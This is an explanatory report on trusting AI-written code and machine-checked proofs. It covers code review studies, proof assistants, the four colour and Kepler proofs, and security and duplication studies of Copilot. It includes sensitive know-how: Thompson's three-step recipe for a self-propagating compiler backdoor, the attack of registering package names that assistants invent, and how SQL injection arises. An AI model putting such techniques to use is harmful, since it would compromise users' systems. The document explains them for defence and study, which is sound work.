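# Code and proofs written by AI that humans cannot review: trust, quality complaints and review standards

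## What review is for and what machine checking can replace

In code review, someone other than the author reads a proposed change to a program before it is added. Michael Fagan first formalized the practice at IBM in 1976, as a scheduled meeting in which the author and reviewers went through the code together. Most software teams now use a lighter process, in which an author submits a *pull request* (a proposed change to a shared code base) and one or two colleagues read the changed lines, write comments, and accept or reject it. In open-source projects, the decision belongs to a *maintainer*, who is also responsible for keeping the software working. The counterpart in mathematics is refereeing, in which experts read a proof before a journal publishes it. Both practices work only while people can read roughly as fast as others write. AI systems now produce programs and proofs faster than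 people can read them, so it matters which parts of a reviewer's work a machine can take over.

Machines already do some of the work of review. A *test* runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the answer the tester expected. *Static analysis* examines code without running it and flags patterns that often go with mistakes or poor style. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) reports that Google's review tool used 110 static analysers. A *specification* states what a program ought to do. It can be a sentence in an email or a mathematical formula. If it is a formula, someone can try to prove that the program meets it for every possible input, not only the tested ones.

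People write such proofs in a *proof assistant*, software with a formal language for definitions, theorems and proofs in which a computer can check every step. The most popular is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura released in 2013, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*. The *formal statement* is the theorem written in the assistant's language, and a checked proof establishes only that statement. The *kernel* is the small part of the software that checks each logical step. Errors elsewhere in the software, or in an AI system that searches for proofs, can't let a false theorem through because the kernel rechecks every proof they produce.

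### Four purposes and one sorting function

A reviewer may want to establish that the work does what the requester asked, that the request was right, that other people can maintain the result, or that at least one person understands it. Careful human reading gives some evidence of each, so reviewers rarely distinguish between them, but a machine check does not cover all four together.

Suppose a payroll office wants its list of payments sorted from smallest to largest. A programmer writes a sorting function and four tests: the empty list, a list with one item, [3, 1, 2] and [9, 8, 4, 6]. All four pass. The programmer then writes a specification and proves in a proof assistant that the function meets it:

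> For every list L, each item in sort(L) is no larger than the item after it.

The kernel correctly accepts the proof, but when the office runs the function on [300, 250, 300], it returns [250, 300]. The function first puts the payments into a set, a data structure that keeps only one copy of each value, so the second payment of 300 disappears and an employee isn't paid. None of the tests contained a repeated value, and the specification doesn't require the function to keep every item, so even a function that always returned an empty list would satisfy it.

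**Does the work do what the requester asked?** Machine checking is strongest on this question. The tests check four inputs, and the proof covers all of them, provided that "what the requester asked" means the written specification. No human reader can be that certain about a sizable program.

The specification should also have required every value to occur in sort(L) exactly as many times as in L. With that clause, the proof fails, because 300 occurs twice in the input and once in the output. A kernel could not have reported the omission, because it only checks a proof against a formal statement. Someone who knows what a payroll is for has to read the statement and check that it matches what the payroll office wanted, because misstated theorems do occur in practice. Two lines of specification take far less reading than the function and its proof. Machines can help, for instance by searching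 for trivial programs that satisfy the specification, such as one that always returns an empty list, but somebody still has to recognise that such a program is wrong.

AI reviewers don't reliably solve this problem. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reports experiments on sets of five Python functions, each with one planted bug. Claude, Anthropic's model, caught every textbook bug in every run. In another set, the code broke only the conventions of a particular trade. For example, an aircraft maintenance rule that should trigger on flight hours *or* flight cycles waited for both. Detection of these bugs by four models from three families ranged from 0% to 100%. Five functions is a tiny sample, but the spread is what one would expect, because a model can't infer the convention from the code if it hasn't already learned it. Stronger models will have learned more of the public conventions,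 but a firm will still have to give them its own unwritten rules in writing.

**Can others maintain it?** Suppose the programmer repairs the bug, but the function is now 400 lines long, with three copies of the same comparison and variables named x1 to x40. It passes every test and has a complete proof. If the office wants payments sorted by date next year, whoever makes that change will find the code hard to work with. The tests and the proof help a little, because the new programmer can rerun them after each edit, and static analysis can flag the duplication and the length. But a reader has to judge whether the design suits the changes that are likely to come.

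No machine check of code or a proof can ensure that a person understands it. Spinellis (2026), in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, points out that in ordinary programming, a programmer who did not understand the code could not change it successfully. A reviewer who receives an AI-written change that has already passed its automated checks does not face that test, and may accept the change in the mistaken belief that they understand it. Spinellis connects this to the illusion of explanatory depth, the finding that people think they can explain devices such as can openers and sewing machines much better than they can.

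Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, sees less need for humans here. He argues that coding agents, AI systems that edit files, run tests and submit changes with little human direction, can meet every stated goal of review at lower cost. He also argues that they can spread knowledge better than a busy colleague, by writing explanations and summaries when a change is merged. He bases this on existing capability results rather than a new experiment, and he keeps human approval for high-risk changes, novel architecture and regulated code where a named person must carry legal responsibility. A good explanation on demand may be worth more than a colleague's fading memory, but nobody learns from an explanation they don't open. An AI reviewer's approval is also a judgement, so it can be wrong in ways that a kernel's check of a proof cannot.

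### Why checking a formal proof is mechanical

One of the oldest rules of logic lets us conclude "Q" from "P" and "if P then Q". A program can check a step that uses this rule by finding the two earlier lines and comparing them symbol by symbol with the pattern, without using the meaning of P. Lean's rules are more elaborate, but its kernel checks proofs in the same mechanical way. It treats a theorem as a type and a proof as an expression, and checks that the expression has that type, much as a compiler refuses to add a number to a name. Because the list of rules is fixed and every step either fits or does not, a longer proof takes more computing time to check but no more judgement, and the result does not depend on whether a professor or a language model wrote it.

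Machine checking a proof shifts trust to the checker's kernel and the formal statement. The kernel is small enough for experts to read and for others to reimplement as an independent checker, which is worth doing because checkers have had bugs.

A proof in prose leaves gaps, marked by phrases such as "similarly" or "it is easy to see", and a reviewer has to do mathematics to decide whether they can be filled. A compiler checks the grammar of ordinary code mechanically, but checking that the code does what it should requires a specification. Even with a specification, Rice's theorem of 1953 rules out any general procedure that decides, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial property of behaviour. Proof assistants get round this obstacle by making the author supply a proof along with the program. The proof may take great ingenuity to find, but it can be checked mechanically.

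The kernel can also certify worthless results. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich told the Simons Foundation that a journal asks whether a paper's mathematics is correct and whether it is interesting, but that Lean checks only correctness, so it will certify even that 17 plus 18 equals 35.

### What human reviewers catch, and how fast they read

Google introduced code review mainly to make developers write code that other developers could understand, rather than to find bugs. The early employee who brought it in told Sadowski and colleagues that this mattered because later developers have to learn from the code. Review also meant that more than one person knew each piece of code, so that knowledge stayed in the company. *Critique*, a later account by the Google engineers Sadowski, Kurnia and Rohlfs, also gives readability and maintainability as the main goal.

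Programmers at Microsoft gave a different motive for review, though the results look similar. In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review*, Bird and Bacchelli surveyed 873 programmers, of whom 44% ranked finding defects as their first reason for reviewing. The researchers then sorted 570 review comments by hand. Only 14% concerned defects, mostly simple logic errors, while 29% proposed improvements to qualities such as readability and consistency. These counts show where reviewers' attention goes, but they understate the value of finding defects, because one comment that stops a serious bug can matter more than fifty about naming.

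*What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?* (Mäntylä and Lassenius, 2009) examined 388 defects from nine industrial reviews and 371 from 23 student reviews. Three quarters did not affect the software's visible behavior but made the code harder to understand or change, so running the program cannot reveal them. The researchers counted as a defect anything the review team agreed was a departure from quality, a broad definition that raises this share. Such defects still slow later work. In one experiment the paper cites, adding a feature to the worse-structured of two equivalent systems took 28% longer, and fixing errors took 36% longer. If tests and proofs replaced review, most of what reviewers found in these reviews would be missed.

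The best-known figures on reading speed come from Cisco, where 50 developers reviewed every change to a teleconferencing product for ten months, ending in May 2006. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* gives the results from 2,500 reviews covering 3.2 million lines:

- The number of defects found per thousand lines dropped sharply once a review covered more than 200 lines, and the article sets 400 as the absolute maximum.
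- Reviewers should go no faster than 400 to 500 lines an hour. Above 1,000, the article concludes, they are probably not looking at the code at all.
- An hour is about as long as a reviewer should spend in one sitting.

Smart Bear, which sells the review tool, ran the analysis, and the statistics are in a separate book rather than the article. Defects found per line is also hard to interpret, because nobody knew how many defects there were to find, and large changes may have contained fewer per line. The 2,500 reviews covered 3.2 million lines, an average of 1,280 lines each, so either a few very large changes account for much of the total or Cisco's developers routinely exceeded the limit derived from their data.

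In *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, Kemerer and Paulk (2009) analysed two sets of programs, 371 and 246, written by developers trained in the Personal Software Process, a method in which people record and review their own work. Review speed significantly affected how well reviews worked, even after controlling for each developer's ability. Reviewers who read 200 lines an hour or less found more than half of the defects, but even careful reviewers at this recommended pace can still miss a large share of them.

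A reasonable review rate is therefore 200 to 400 lines an hour, for about an hour at a time, with the lower figure for code where mistakes would be serious. Both studies concern code that people wrote. AI-written code may well take longer to review: 91% of the Microsoft respondents told Bird and Bacchelli that unfamiliar files take longer, and a file written by an agent may be unfamiliar to everyone on the team. *Does Order Matter?* (2026) notes in its survey of earlier research that reviews involving many files, or bugs spread across distant parts of a program, often exceed a person's working memory.

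Code reviews at Google are well within these limits. Across about 9 million changes between 2014 and 2016, Sadowski and colleagues found a median size of 24 lines and a median of one reviewer per change. The median developer spent 2.6 hours a week reviewing.

### Unread and unreadable

If a piece of work is unreviewed because nobody has read it, a team can fix that by assigning a reader. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that in mid-2025 more than half of the agent-written pull requests merged by public projects had received no human review. By early 2026 that share had fallen toward the rate for human-written pull requests, which held steady at about 14%. They warn that such trends are fragile, because whether agents' work gets more or less independent review than people's depends on whether the developer who launched the agent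 counts as a reviewer or as the author.

"Nobody could read it" is a claim about reviewers' capacity. At 200 to 400 lines an hour, a change of 10,000 lines takes 25 to 50 hours to review, which would take the median Google developer ten to nineteen weeks. A million lines would take that developer 18 to 37 years. A hundred people could split the million lines and finish in 25 to 50 hours each, but none of them would have read the whole change. Even a short proof can be unreadable if each step is valid but no one can see why the author took it.

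Neither condition casts doubt on a formal proof's correctness as long as the kernel is sound and somebody has read the formal statement and the definitions it uses. Ordinary code without a full specification has no equivalent safeguard.

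## 1976 to 2020: computer proofs too long to read

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken announced a proof of the four colour theorem, the first famous proof that no person could check in full. The theorem says that four colours are enough for any map if countries that share a stretch of border, not just a point, must have different colours. Thomas's *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem* recounts that Francis Guthrie first suspected this in 1852, while colouring a map of the counties of England. Part of the proof was a calculation far too long to do by hand, and Theorem of the Day credits a colleague, John Koch, with the computer checking. The proof had neither a kernel nor a formal statement.

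### What the computer did in the four colour proof

The proof starts with the assumption that some map needs five colours. If we take such a map with as few countries as possible, every smaller map needs only four. If this map contained a country with just three neighbours, we could give its land to one of them, colour the smaller map with four colours, and then restore the country. Its neighbours would use at most three colours, leaving a fourth free for it, so the map wouldn't need five. The smallest counterexample therefore can't contain such a country. Mathematicians call a patch of countries *reducible* if an argument of this kind rules it out. They call a list of patches *unavoidable* if every smallest counterexample has to contain at least one of them. An unavoidable list in which every patch is reducible proves the theorem.

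Alfred Kempe tried this in 1879 with a very short list. Every map has a country with five or fewer neighbours, and he thought he could show that each case was reducible. His argument for five neighbours was wrong, but nobody noticed for eleven years. Appel and Haken replaced that case with a list of nearly 1,500 larger patches.

The computer tested whether the patches were reducible. In the simplest form of the test, a program tries every colouring of the ring of countries around a patch. It checks that each colouring either extends into the patch or can be turned into one that does by swapping two colours along a chain of countries. A ring of 14 countries has 199,291 colourings, even when those that differ only in the names of the colours are counted as one.

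Appel and Haken showed by hand that the list was unavoidable, using Heinrich Heesch's *discharging* method. They gave each country a charge of six minus its number of neighbours. In the maps that the proof considers, these charges always add up to 12. Moving charge between nearby countries by fixed rules keeps the total at 12, so some country must end up with a positive charge. They then checked about 10,000 cases to show that one of the listed patches lies close to that country.

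Many mathematicians had expected such a simple statement to have a proof that explained why it was true, but this proof relied on assembly-language programs for an IBM mainframe. Programs can have bugs, and nobody had proved that these computed what the mathematics required. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that a mathematician must be able to survey a proof, and that nobody could survey this one. Two decades after the announcement, Robertson, Sanders and colleagues wrote that the proof was still not fully accepted. They doubted the hand-checked part as well as the program, because that part was so complicated and tedious that, as far as they knew, nobody had independently checked all of it.

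Their own proof, published in 1997, cut the list to 633 patches, and they released the programs so that others could rerun them. *An Unavoidable Set of D-Reducible Configurations* (Steinberger, 2009) instead used a longer list of 2,822 patches that all pass the simplest test, but it too needed a computer.

Georges Gonthier answered the doubts about correctness in 2005 by finishing a formal proof of the whole theorem in the proof assistant Coq. He formalized the programs along with the mathematics, so a sceptic no longer had to trust the original code or read thousands of cases. The work also clarified the mathematics, and Casselman (2008), in *About the Cover*, remarks that making a proof rigorous enough for a computer often makes the original much clearer to people. But Gonthier's proof still goes through hundreds of patches, and nobody has found a short reason why four colours are enough.

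### Trust as a social process

While mathematicians argued about the four colour theorem, some computer scientists were trying to prove programs correct. Tony Hoare had published a logic for such proofs in 1969. According to an article in Communications of the ACM, he hoped that people would one day have to worry only about the reliability of the electronics. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued that the project was bound to fail because its supporters misunderstood why mathematicians believe proofs.

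They describe a proof as a message that a mathematician explains to colleagues, circulates in draft and sends to referees. If the result is interesting, others restate it in their own terms, generalize it and use it in other fields, and each use is another chance to find a mistake. They also describe two groups of topologists, one American and one Japanese, who reached contradictory results by long calculations. The groups exchanged proofs, and neither could find an error in the other's. A third group's separate proof agreed with the American result and tipped the balance in its favor.

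Formal proofs about programs get none of this attention, because they are long, shallow and dull. De Millo and his co-authors imagined a programmer who feeds 300 lines into an automatic verifier and gets back a 20,000-line proof and the word "VERIFIED". Since nobody will read the proof, people must believe it "blindly, as a pure act of faith, or not at all".

Two of their other arguments apply whether or not anyone reads the proof. The first is that no formal proof can show that a formal specification matches what users want, because what users want is informal. The second is that real specifications are huge and keep changing. The French national railway's payroll used more than 3,000 pay rates, and the three authors saw no reason to think that a proof would still hold after a change of even one line to the program.

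In *A political pamphlet from the Middle Ages*, Dijkstra had already attacked a 1977 version of the paper. He said that it simply portrayed program proofs as long and ugly, then concluded that nobody would want to share them. He wrote that researchers in the field exchanged such proofs all the time, and that a well-chosen formal argument was usually the most concise one available.

More replies came in the letters that make up Communications of the ACM's *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (1979):

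- Leslie Lamport compared programmers who rely on testing to geometers before Euclid, who could only try out a theorem on a few diagrams.
- W. D. Maurer pointed out that nobody reads the machine code that a compiler produces either. People trust the compiler, and he hoped they would come to trust verifiers in the same way.
- Maurer also argued that proofs can survive changes. If a program has a main part and *n* subroutines, it needs *n* + 1 proofs, and an edit to one subroutine leaves most of them intact.
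- Harvey Abramson, who sided with the paper, asked who would verify the verifier.

Maurer conceded that a verified program might still post a cheque for $0.00 because its specification did not forbid it. He also admitted that verification was "hideously expensive", at about $10,000 for a two-page program that writes cheques. De Millo and his co-authors replied that there was no objective evidence that verification worked even as well as ad hoc testing.

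Maurer's compiler analogy has held up better than the claim that an unread proof is worthless. The social process doesn't have to cover 20,000 lines of proof if it can cover the few hundred lines of program that check them. The missing evidence came later. A reader's comment under Lipton (2019), *A Polemical Overreach*, cites an experiment on C compilers with Csmith, which generates random test programs. Csmith found bugs in every compiler tested, but after about six processor-years it had found none in the verified part of CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof. By then the 1979 paper had reduced funding for program verification and discouraged students from entering the field, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2021).

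The objection about specifications still stands. Lipton, looking back after forty years, was still asking who proves that the specification is correct.

### The Kepler conjecture

In 1611 Johannes Kepler claimed that no arrangement of equal balls fills more space than the one greengrocers use for oranges, which fills π/√18 of it, or about 74%. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson proved this in 1998 with a long text and three large pieces of computer code. The referees checked many individual claims and found each one essentially correct, but they couldn't check everything. The full proof appeared only in 2006, without their complete certification, as Hales, Adams and colleagues (2015) recount in *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*.

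In January 2003 Hales announced Flyspeck, a project to produce a proof that a machine could check. It took until August 2014. The final paper has 22 authors, and five doctoral theses came directly out of the work.

The proof assumes that a denser packing exists and shows that it would have to contain a particular kind of small cluster of balls around a central one. The layout of each cluster gives a graph, and a program lists every graph that meets the required conditions. For each graph, other programs write down inequalities that the distances and angles would have to satisfy, and show that no solution exists. A toy example from the paper has four inequalities:

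> x − 1.42y ≤ 3.15, x + y ≤ 6, x ≥ 5, y ≥ 0

Multiplying the second inequality by 1.42 and adding it to the first cancels the y terms and leaves 2.42x ≤ 11.67. So x is less than 4.83, which contradicts x ≥ 5. Someone has to find the multipliers, but after that the check is simple arithmetic. Flyspeck used unverified software to find them, because wrong multipliers would have failed the check.

| Part of the formal proof | Size | Time to check |
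|---|---|---|
| Main argument | rewritten as a book, with an 84-page appendix | about 5 hours |
| List of possible graphs | 18,762, from a search through about 2 billion | a few hours |
| Systems of linear inequalities | 43,078 | about 15 hours |
| Nonlinear inequalities | more than 23,000 | about 5,000 processor-hours |

A second run of the nonlinear inequalities, at Radboud University in October 2014, took 9,370 processor-hours and gave identical results.

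Most of the proof is in the proof assistant HOL Light, whose kernel has ten rules of inference and a few hundred lines of code. The team also replayed the main argument in HOL Zero, a separately written checker. The formal statement is short enough to read in a minute. It describes a packing of balls of radius 1 by the set of their centres:

> For every packing there is a number c such that, for every r ≥ 1, at most πr³/√18 + cr² centres lie within distance r of the origin.

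A container of radius r has r³ times the volume of one ball, so dividing by r³ gives a density of at most π/√18 + c/r, and c/r approaches zero as the container grows. To help readers trust the definitions behind this statement, the team also proved basic facts about them, for instance that the formal square root of x gives x when squared.

Formalization revealed hundreds of small errors. The most serious was in the hardest part of the original text, and *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2009) is part of the work that repaired it. The team also found a bug in the program that listed the graphs. It hadn't affected the 1998 proof, but it caused an early draft of the new version to miss two graphs. The referees were therefore right to believe the theorem without certifying the proof. Hales and colleagues still don't claim that the original is free of errors, because they formalized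 a rewritten version.

People still had to check some things. The list of graphs came from a different proof assistant, Isabelle, and somebody translated the statement about the list into HOL Light by hand. The team thought this translation was the most likely place for a mistake. Mark Adams, a co-author, wrote that an auditor of such a project should assume malicious intent, because someone under pressure to finish might exploit a flaw in the software.

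### Scholze's request

In December 2020 Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist, challenged people who worked with proof assistants to check a proof that he and Dustin Clausen had produced. Their theorem was about what they called liquid vector spaces, which they hoped to use to rebuild parts of analysis with algebraic methods. Scholze thought it might be his most important theorem, but the argument was so intricate that he still had doubts, and he suspected that nobody else had gone through the details.

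Johan Commelin led a group that took up the challenge in Lean. They broke the argument into small lemmas that contributors could prove without following the rest, and Lean checked that the pieces fitted together. By June 2021 they had checked the part that worried Scholze, and they finished the whole theorem in July 2022. This was much faster than Flyspeck, which took eleven years, although this proof had no enormous calculations to verify.

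Scholze said he could never hold all the objects in the proof in his head at once. Lean kept track of them, so he could be sure of the result without surveying the whole argument in the way Tymoczko had demanded. He also came to understand better what made the proof work, and Commelin found a simpler substitute for one of its more complex parts.

One reader of Lipton's 2019 post had claimed that nobody can formalize a proof that isn't well understood. The liquid vector spaces project suggests that someone must understand each piece, but nobody has to understand the whole. At least one person understood each lemma, because a person had to write it in Lean. When a machine writes the formal proof, no person needs to understand the lemmas.

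### Thompson's compiler

A proof checker is itself a program, so reading its source code may not be enough. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained why in his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. Programmers write source code, and a compiler translates it into the binary code that the machine runs. The compiler is usually written in the language it compiles, so each version builds the next. Thompson described how to abuse this:

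1. Add a rule to the compiler's source so that, whenever it compiles the Unix login program, it inserts code that accepts a secret password.
2. Add another rule so that, whenever it compiles a compiler, it inserts both rules.
3. Compile this source once, install the resulting binary, and delete both rules from the source.

A reviewer could now read every line of the compiler's and the login program's source code without finding anything wrong. But the installed compiler still puts the secret password into the login program, and it puts both rules into every new compiler built with it. Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code protects users from tools they can't trust, and added that an attacker could hide the same trick at a lower level, even in the hardware's microcode.

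The best defence is to reach the same result by an independent route. In 2005 David A. Wheeler worked out a way to do this for compilers. The tester uses a second, unrelated compiler to build the suspect compiler from its clean source, builds that source again with the result, and compares the output with the suspect binary, bit for bit. If the two match, the binary contains nothing that isn't in its source, unless someone has planted the same trick in both compilers.

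Replaying the Kepler proof in HOL Zero applies the same idea to kernels and makes an undetected kernel bug very unlikely. It helps less against Thompson's attack, because HOL Light and HOL Zero are both written in the language OCaml. An accidental compiler bug would have to make the kernel accept exactly the false step the proof needed, which is implausible, but Adams's advice to assume malice applies to compilers too.

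### Who understands the result

By 2020 there was little reason to doubt the logic of a long machine-checked proof just because nobody had read it. The social process that De Millo and his co-authors described still mattered, but people could apply it to the checker, the theorem's statement and the definitions.

None of this helps anyone understand the theorem better. Lipton contrasts Hales's work with Maryna Viazovska's proof of the best way to pack balls in eight dimensions. Several mathematicians understood her proof within days, and within a week she and four others had adapted it to 24 dimensions. The comparison is a little unfair to Hales, because a central inequality in his proof has since settled two other open problems in geometry. But Hales made that connection himself, after years of working on the argument by hand.

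## 2021 to 2024: the first complaints about machine-written code

In June 2021 the code-hosting site GitHub released a trial version of Copilot, a tool that suggests the next lines of a program as a programmer types. Copilot ran on Codex, a model that OpenAI built by further training GPT-3 on public code from GitHub. ChatGPT, then based on a GPT-3.5 model, followed at the end of 2022. These tools wrote code but didn't run it, so the person who accepted a suggestion was often the only check on it.

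A model of this kind produces a likely continuation of the text it receives. As Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, the likeliest code isn't necessarily the best, and Codex had learned from a great deal of code that nobody had vetted. Complaints about the results fall into six kinds:

| Complaint | Example | What can expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong but plausible answers | a fluent explanation with a faulty program | a well-chosen test, or a reader who knows the subject |
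| Security flaws | a database command that an attacker can rewrite | a security scanner, for known patterns |
| Invented functions | a call to a library that doesn't exist | usually just running the program |
| Duplication | a fourth copy of the same routine | static analysis, for near-exact copies |
| Needless length | forty lines that repeat what an existing function does | a reader who knows the rest of the project |
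| Missing or useless documentation | a comment that repeats the line below it | a reader who has to change the code |

Wrong answers, security flaws and invented functions can do harm as soon as someone uses the program. Duplication, length and poor documentation are harder to measure because they mostly cause no problems until someone has to change the code.

### Why Stack Overflow banned ChatGPT

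Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, banned answers written with ChatGPT in December 2022, within days of the chatbot's release. In the announcement, which Willison (2022) quotes, the moderators said that ChatGPT's answers were often wrong but typically looked as if they might be good. The answers also took almost no effort to produce, and people who couldn't or wouldn't check them had posted thousands. Someone who knew the subject often had to read an answer in detail to show that it was bad, and the site didn't have enough volunteers to do this.

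Suppose, for example, that an answer takes half an hour to write and five minutes to check. One checker can then keep up with six writers. If a chatbot cuts the writing to one minute and checking still takes five, each person posting answers needs five checkers.

The moderators responded by acting against users instead of judging each post. *OpenAI's ChatGPT Banned From Coding Q&A Forum Stack Overflow for Wrong Answers* (2022) reports that they would penalise anyone they believed was still posting ChatGPT's answers, "even if the posts would otherwise be acceptable". They accepted losing some correct answers because finding them took too much reading.

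The ban is better evidence of how much work it takes to check answers than of how accurate GPT-3.5 was. VICE's *Stack Overflow Bans ChatGPT For Constantly Giving Wrong Answers* reports that the moderators called the average rate of correct answers too low, but they were judging whatever people chose to post, and some of those people had little reason to be careful. In the *Community policy on AI-generated answers (e.g. ChatGPT)* thread on the Python language's forum, one participant noted that users and bots could post such answers to build up a reputation. A more accurate model would have produced fewer bad answers, but someone would still have had to read every answer to find them. Stack Overflow later extended the ban to all generative AI, including its use to reword a person's own answer.

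### Security flaws in Copilot's suggestions

Pearce and colleagues ran the first systematic security test of Copilot in August 2021, during its technical preview. They started from a list of the 25 most dangerous kinds of software weakness, published by the research organisation MITRE, and left out seven that were hard to judge from a single file. For each of the other 18, they prepared three unfinished programs that stopped where an obvious continuation could introduce the weakness. They asked Copilot for 25 suggestions for each program and discarded duplicates and code that would not compile. They checked most of the rest with GitHub's static analyser, CodeQL, and the remainder by hand.

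In one scenario, Pearce and colleagues used a comment to ask Copilot for code that converts three randomly generated numbers to text. Copilot's top suggestion set aside 32 characters for each number, although a number of that type can need 48. Writing past the end of that space can overwrite other data, which may let an attacker take control of the machine. But on the Ubuntu system used in the study, the random numbers have at most ten digits before the decimal point, so they would always fit. The researchers counted such weaknesses whether or not anyone could exploit them.

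About half of the 513 programs in C contained the weakness under test, as did 38% of the 571 in Python. Two further experiments, one on the wording of the prompt and one on hardware designs, brought the total to 89 scenarios and 1,689 programs, of which about 40% were vulnerable. Copilot's top suggestion was vulnerable 39% of the time, which made it hardly safer than the others. This matters because a novice is likely to accept the first suggestion.

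The experiment on prompts used a single task, deleting an email address from a database. Code that pastes the user's text straight into a database command lets an attacker type a command in place of an address, a flaw called *SQL injection*. With the standard prompt, 6 of 25 suggestions had this flaw. When the researchers added another database function to the file, none of 18 suggestions had the flaw if the function was secure, compared with 17 of 18 if it was insecure. Adding a comment that someone had fixed an SQL injection flaw seemed to raise the number from 6 to 12 of 25. The samples are too small to say much about the effect of a single comment, but the difference between 0 and 17 out of 18 is very unlikely to be due to chance. Copilot tended to follow the style of the surrounding code, so a team with insecure code could expect more insecure suggestions.

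The 40% figure comes from situations the researchers chose in which mistakes were likely, so it doesn't show how much of the code people wrote with Copilot was insecure. The researchers also didn't have human programmers attempt the same tasks for comparison. They checked each program for only one weakness, so some of the programs they counted as safe probably had others, and they didn't check whether the programs did what the prompt asked.

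*Assessing the Security of GitHub Copilot Generated Code* (2023) repeated part of the test on a later version of Copilot. The share of insecure suggestions fell from 36.54% to 27.25%, according to the summary in *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024). *Security Weaknesses of Copilot-Generated Code in GitHub Projects* (2023), by another group, examined Copilot-written code that people had kept in their projects and reported that Copilot Chat, a conversational version of the tool, could fix some of the security flaws.

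### Programmers who trusted the assistant

In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) tested whether programmers notice and reject bad suggestions. They gave 47 people, about 85% of them students, five short programming tasks that involved security. They randomly assigned 33 to work with an assistant that ran on OpenAI's codex-davinci-002 and the other 14 to work without one. Everyone could search the web.

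| Task | Secure answers with the assistant | Secure answers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one directory only | 12% | 29% |
| Add a record to a database | 36% | 50% |

The fifth task, in the language C, showed no clear difference. The assistant kept answering in other languages, and nobody copied its output directly.

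These percentages represent very few people. On the signing task, only one person with the assistant and three without it wrote a secure answer. The paper's abstract says the assistant group wrote "significantly less secure code", which is stronger than the full analysis supports. After adjusting for experience and training, the researchers got a p-value of 0.056 for all tasks together, meaning a gap at least this large would occur about 5.6% of the time if the assistant made no difference. No single task met the stricter threshold they used to account for running several tests. On the database task, they write that 7% of the control group's answers were open to SQL injection, but their table has 21%, which would make the difference from the assistant group's 36% much smaller.

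On every task, people with the assistant rated their answers as more secure, on average, than people without it did. Among those with the assistant, people who wrote insecure answers also tended to trust it more. On the file task, their average trust rating was 4.0, compared with 1.5 for those who wrote secure answers, although only four people with the assistant did so. One participant, unsure about a detail of the cryptography, said, "I will test this later but I'll trust my AI for now".

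Another participant did test the assistant's code for signing messages. It failed at first because a line that loads a library was missing. The participant worked out the problem from the error message, added the line, wrote some tests and submitted the program when it passed. The program signed messages correctly but insecurely, and the tests missed this because they checked only whether it worked.

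In an earlier experiment by Sandoval and others, programmers writing C with a weaker Codex model introduced only about 10% more security bugs than those without an assistant, according to *Using AI Assistants in Software Development*. Perry and colleagues consider that result inconclusive. But neither study found that the assistant did clear harm in C, so the task and how people used the tool may have mattered as much as the model.

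### Invented functions and packages

Codex sometimes called functions that did not exist. Pearce and colleagues found such calls in Copilot's suggestions and counted them as safe, since a function that doesn't exist contains no weakness. An invented function is usually one of the easier mistakes to catch, because the program fails the first time it reaches the call.

An invented *package* is more dangerous. A package is a bundle of ready-made code that programmers download by name from a public registry. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* reports that the security researcher Lanyado found AI assistants recommending packages that didn't exist, and developers installing them once someone had registered the names. An attacker can register an invented name and fill the package with malicious code. The program no longer fails, so the programmer gets no warning. Lanyado's finding shows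 that the attack was possible, but not how often each model invented a name.

### Duplicated and overlong code

GitClear, which sells code-analysis tools, produced the best-known figures on duplication. In *Coding on Copilot* (2024), Harding and Kloster classified 153 million changed lines from 2020 to 2023, about two thirds from private companies and the rest from open-source projects. They called a line *moved* if a developer cut it from one place and pasted it in another, as often happens when people reorganise code for reuse. A line counted as *copy/pasted* if it appeared in several places within one set of changes. *Churn* was the share of lines that someone reversed or substantially rewrote within two weeks.

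| Year | Moved | Copy/pasted | Churn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 25.0% | 8.3% | 3.3% |
| 2021 | 24.8% | 8.4% | 3.6% |
| 2022 | 20.5% | 9.4% | 4.0% |
| 2023 | 16.9% | 10.5% | 5.5% |

GitClear's second report, *AI Copilot Code Quality* (2025), covers 211 million lines of code and adds data for 2024, the first year in which copy/pasted lines outnumbered moved ones. Bowley's *Gitclear's latest report indicates GenAI is having a negative impact* (2025) notes that the share of moved lines fell below 10%, and Maric puts the copy/pasted share at 12.3%. The size of the increase in copied code depends on what counts as a copy. GitClear advertises a fourfold increase in cloned code, while LeadDev's *How AI generated code compounds technical debt* (2025) reports an eightfold increase in duplicated blocks of five or more lines.

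Harding and Kloster plausibly suggest that repeating a routine was easier than finding the existing one because Copilot could suggest new lines but never suggested moving or deleting old ones. If so, some of the duplication came from the tool's design and not from the model. Duplication causes trouble later, when someone fixes a bug in one copy and misses the others. Kin Lane, who has worked in technology for 35 years, told LeadDev that he had never seen "so much technical debt being created in such a short period of time". Technical debt is the later work that badly structured code creates.

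GitClear couldn't tell which lines AI had written. It took its figures for AI use from surveys, and LeadDev's *Three Themes of AI Code Sabotage* (2025) shows that GitClear was only beginning to collect direct data in late 2025. The first report emphasizes a correlation of 0.98 between churn and Copilot use, but this rests on four yearly figures and rough estimates of use, and almost any two things that rose over those years would correlate. The number of projects in the data also grew from 497 to 1,294, so the later years cover a different mix of software.

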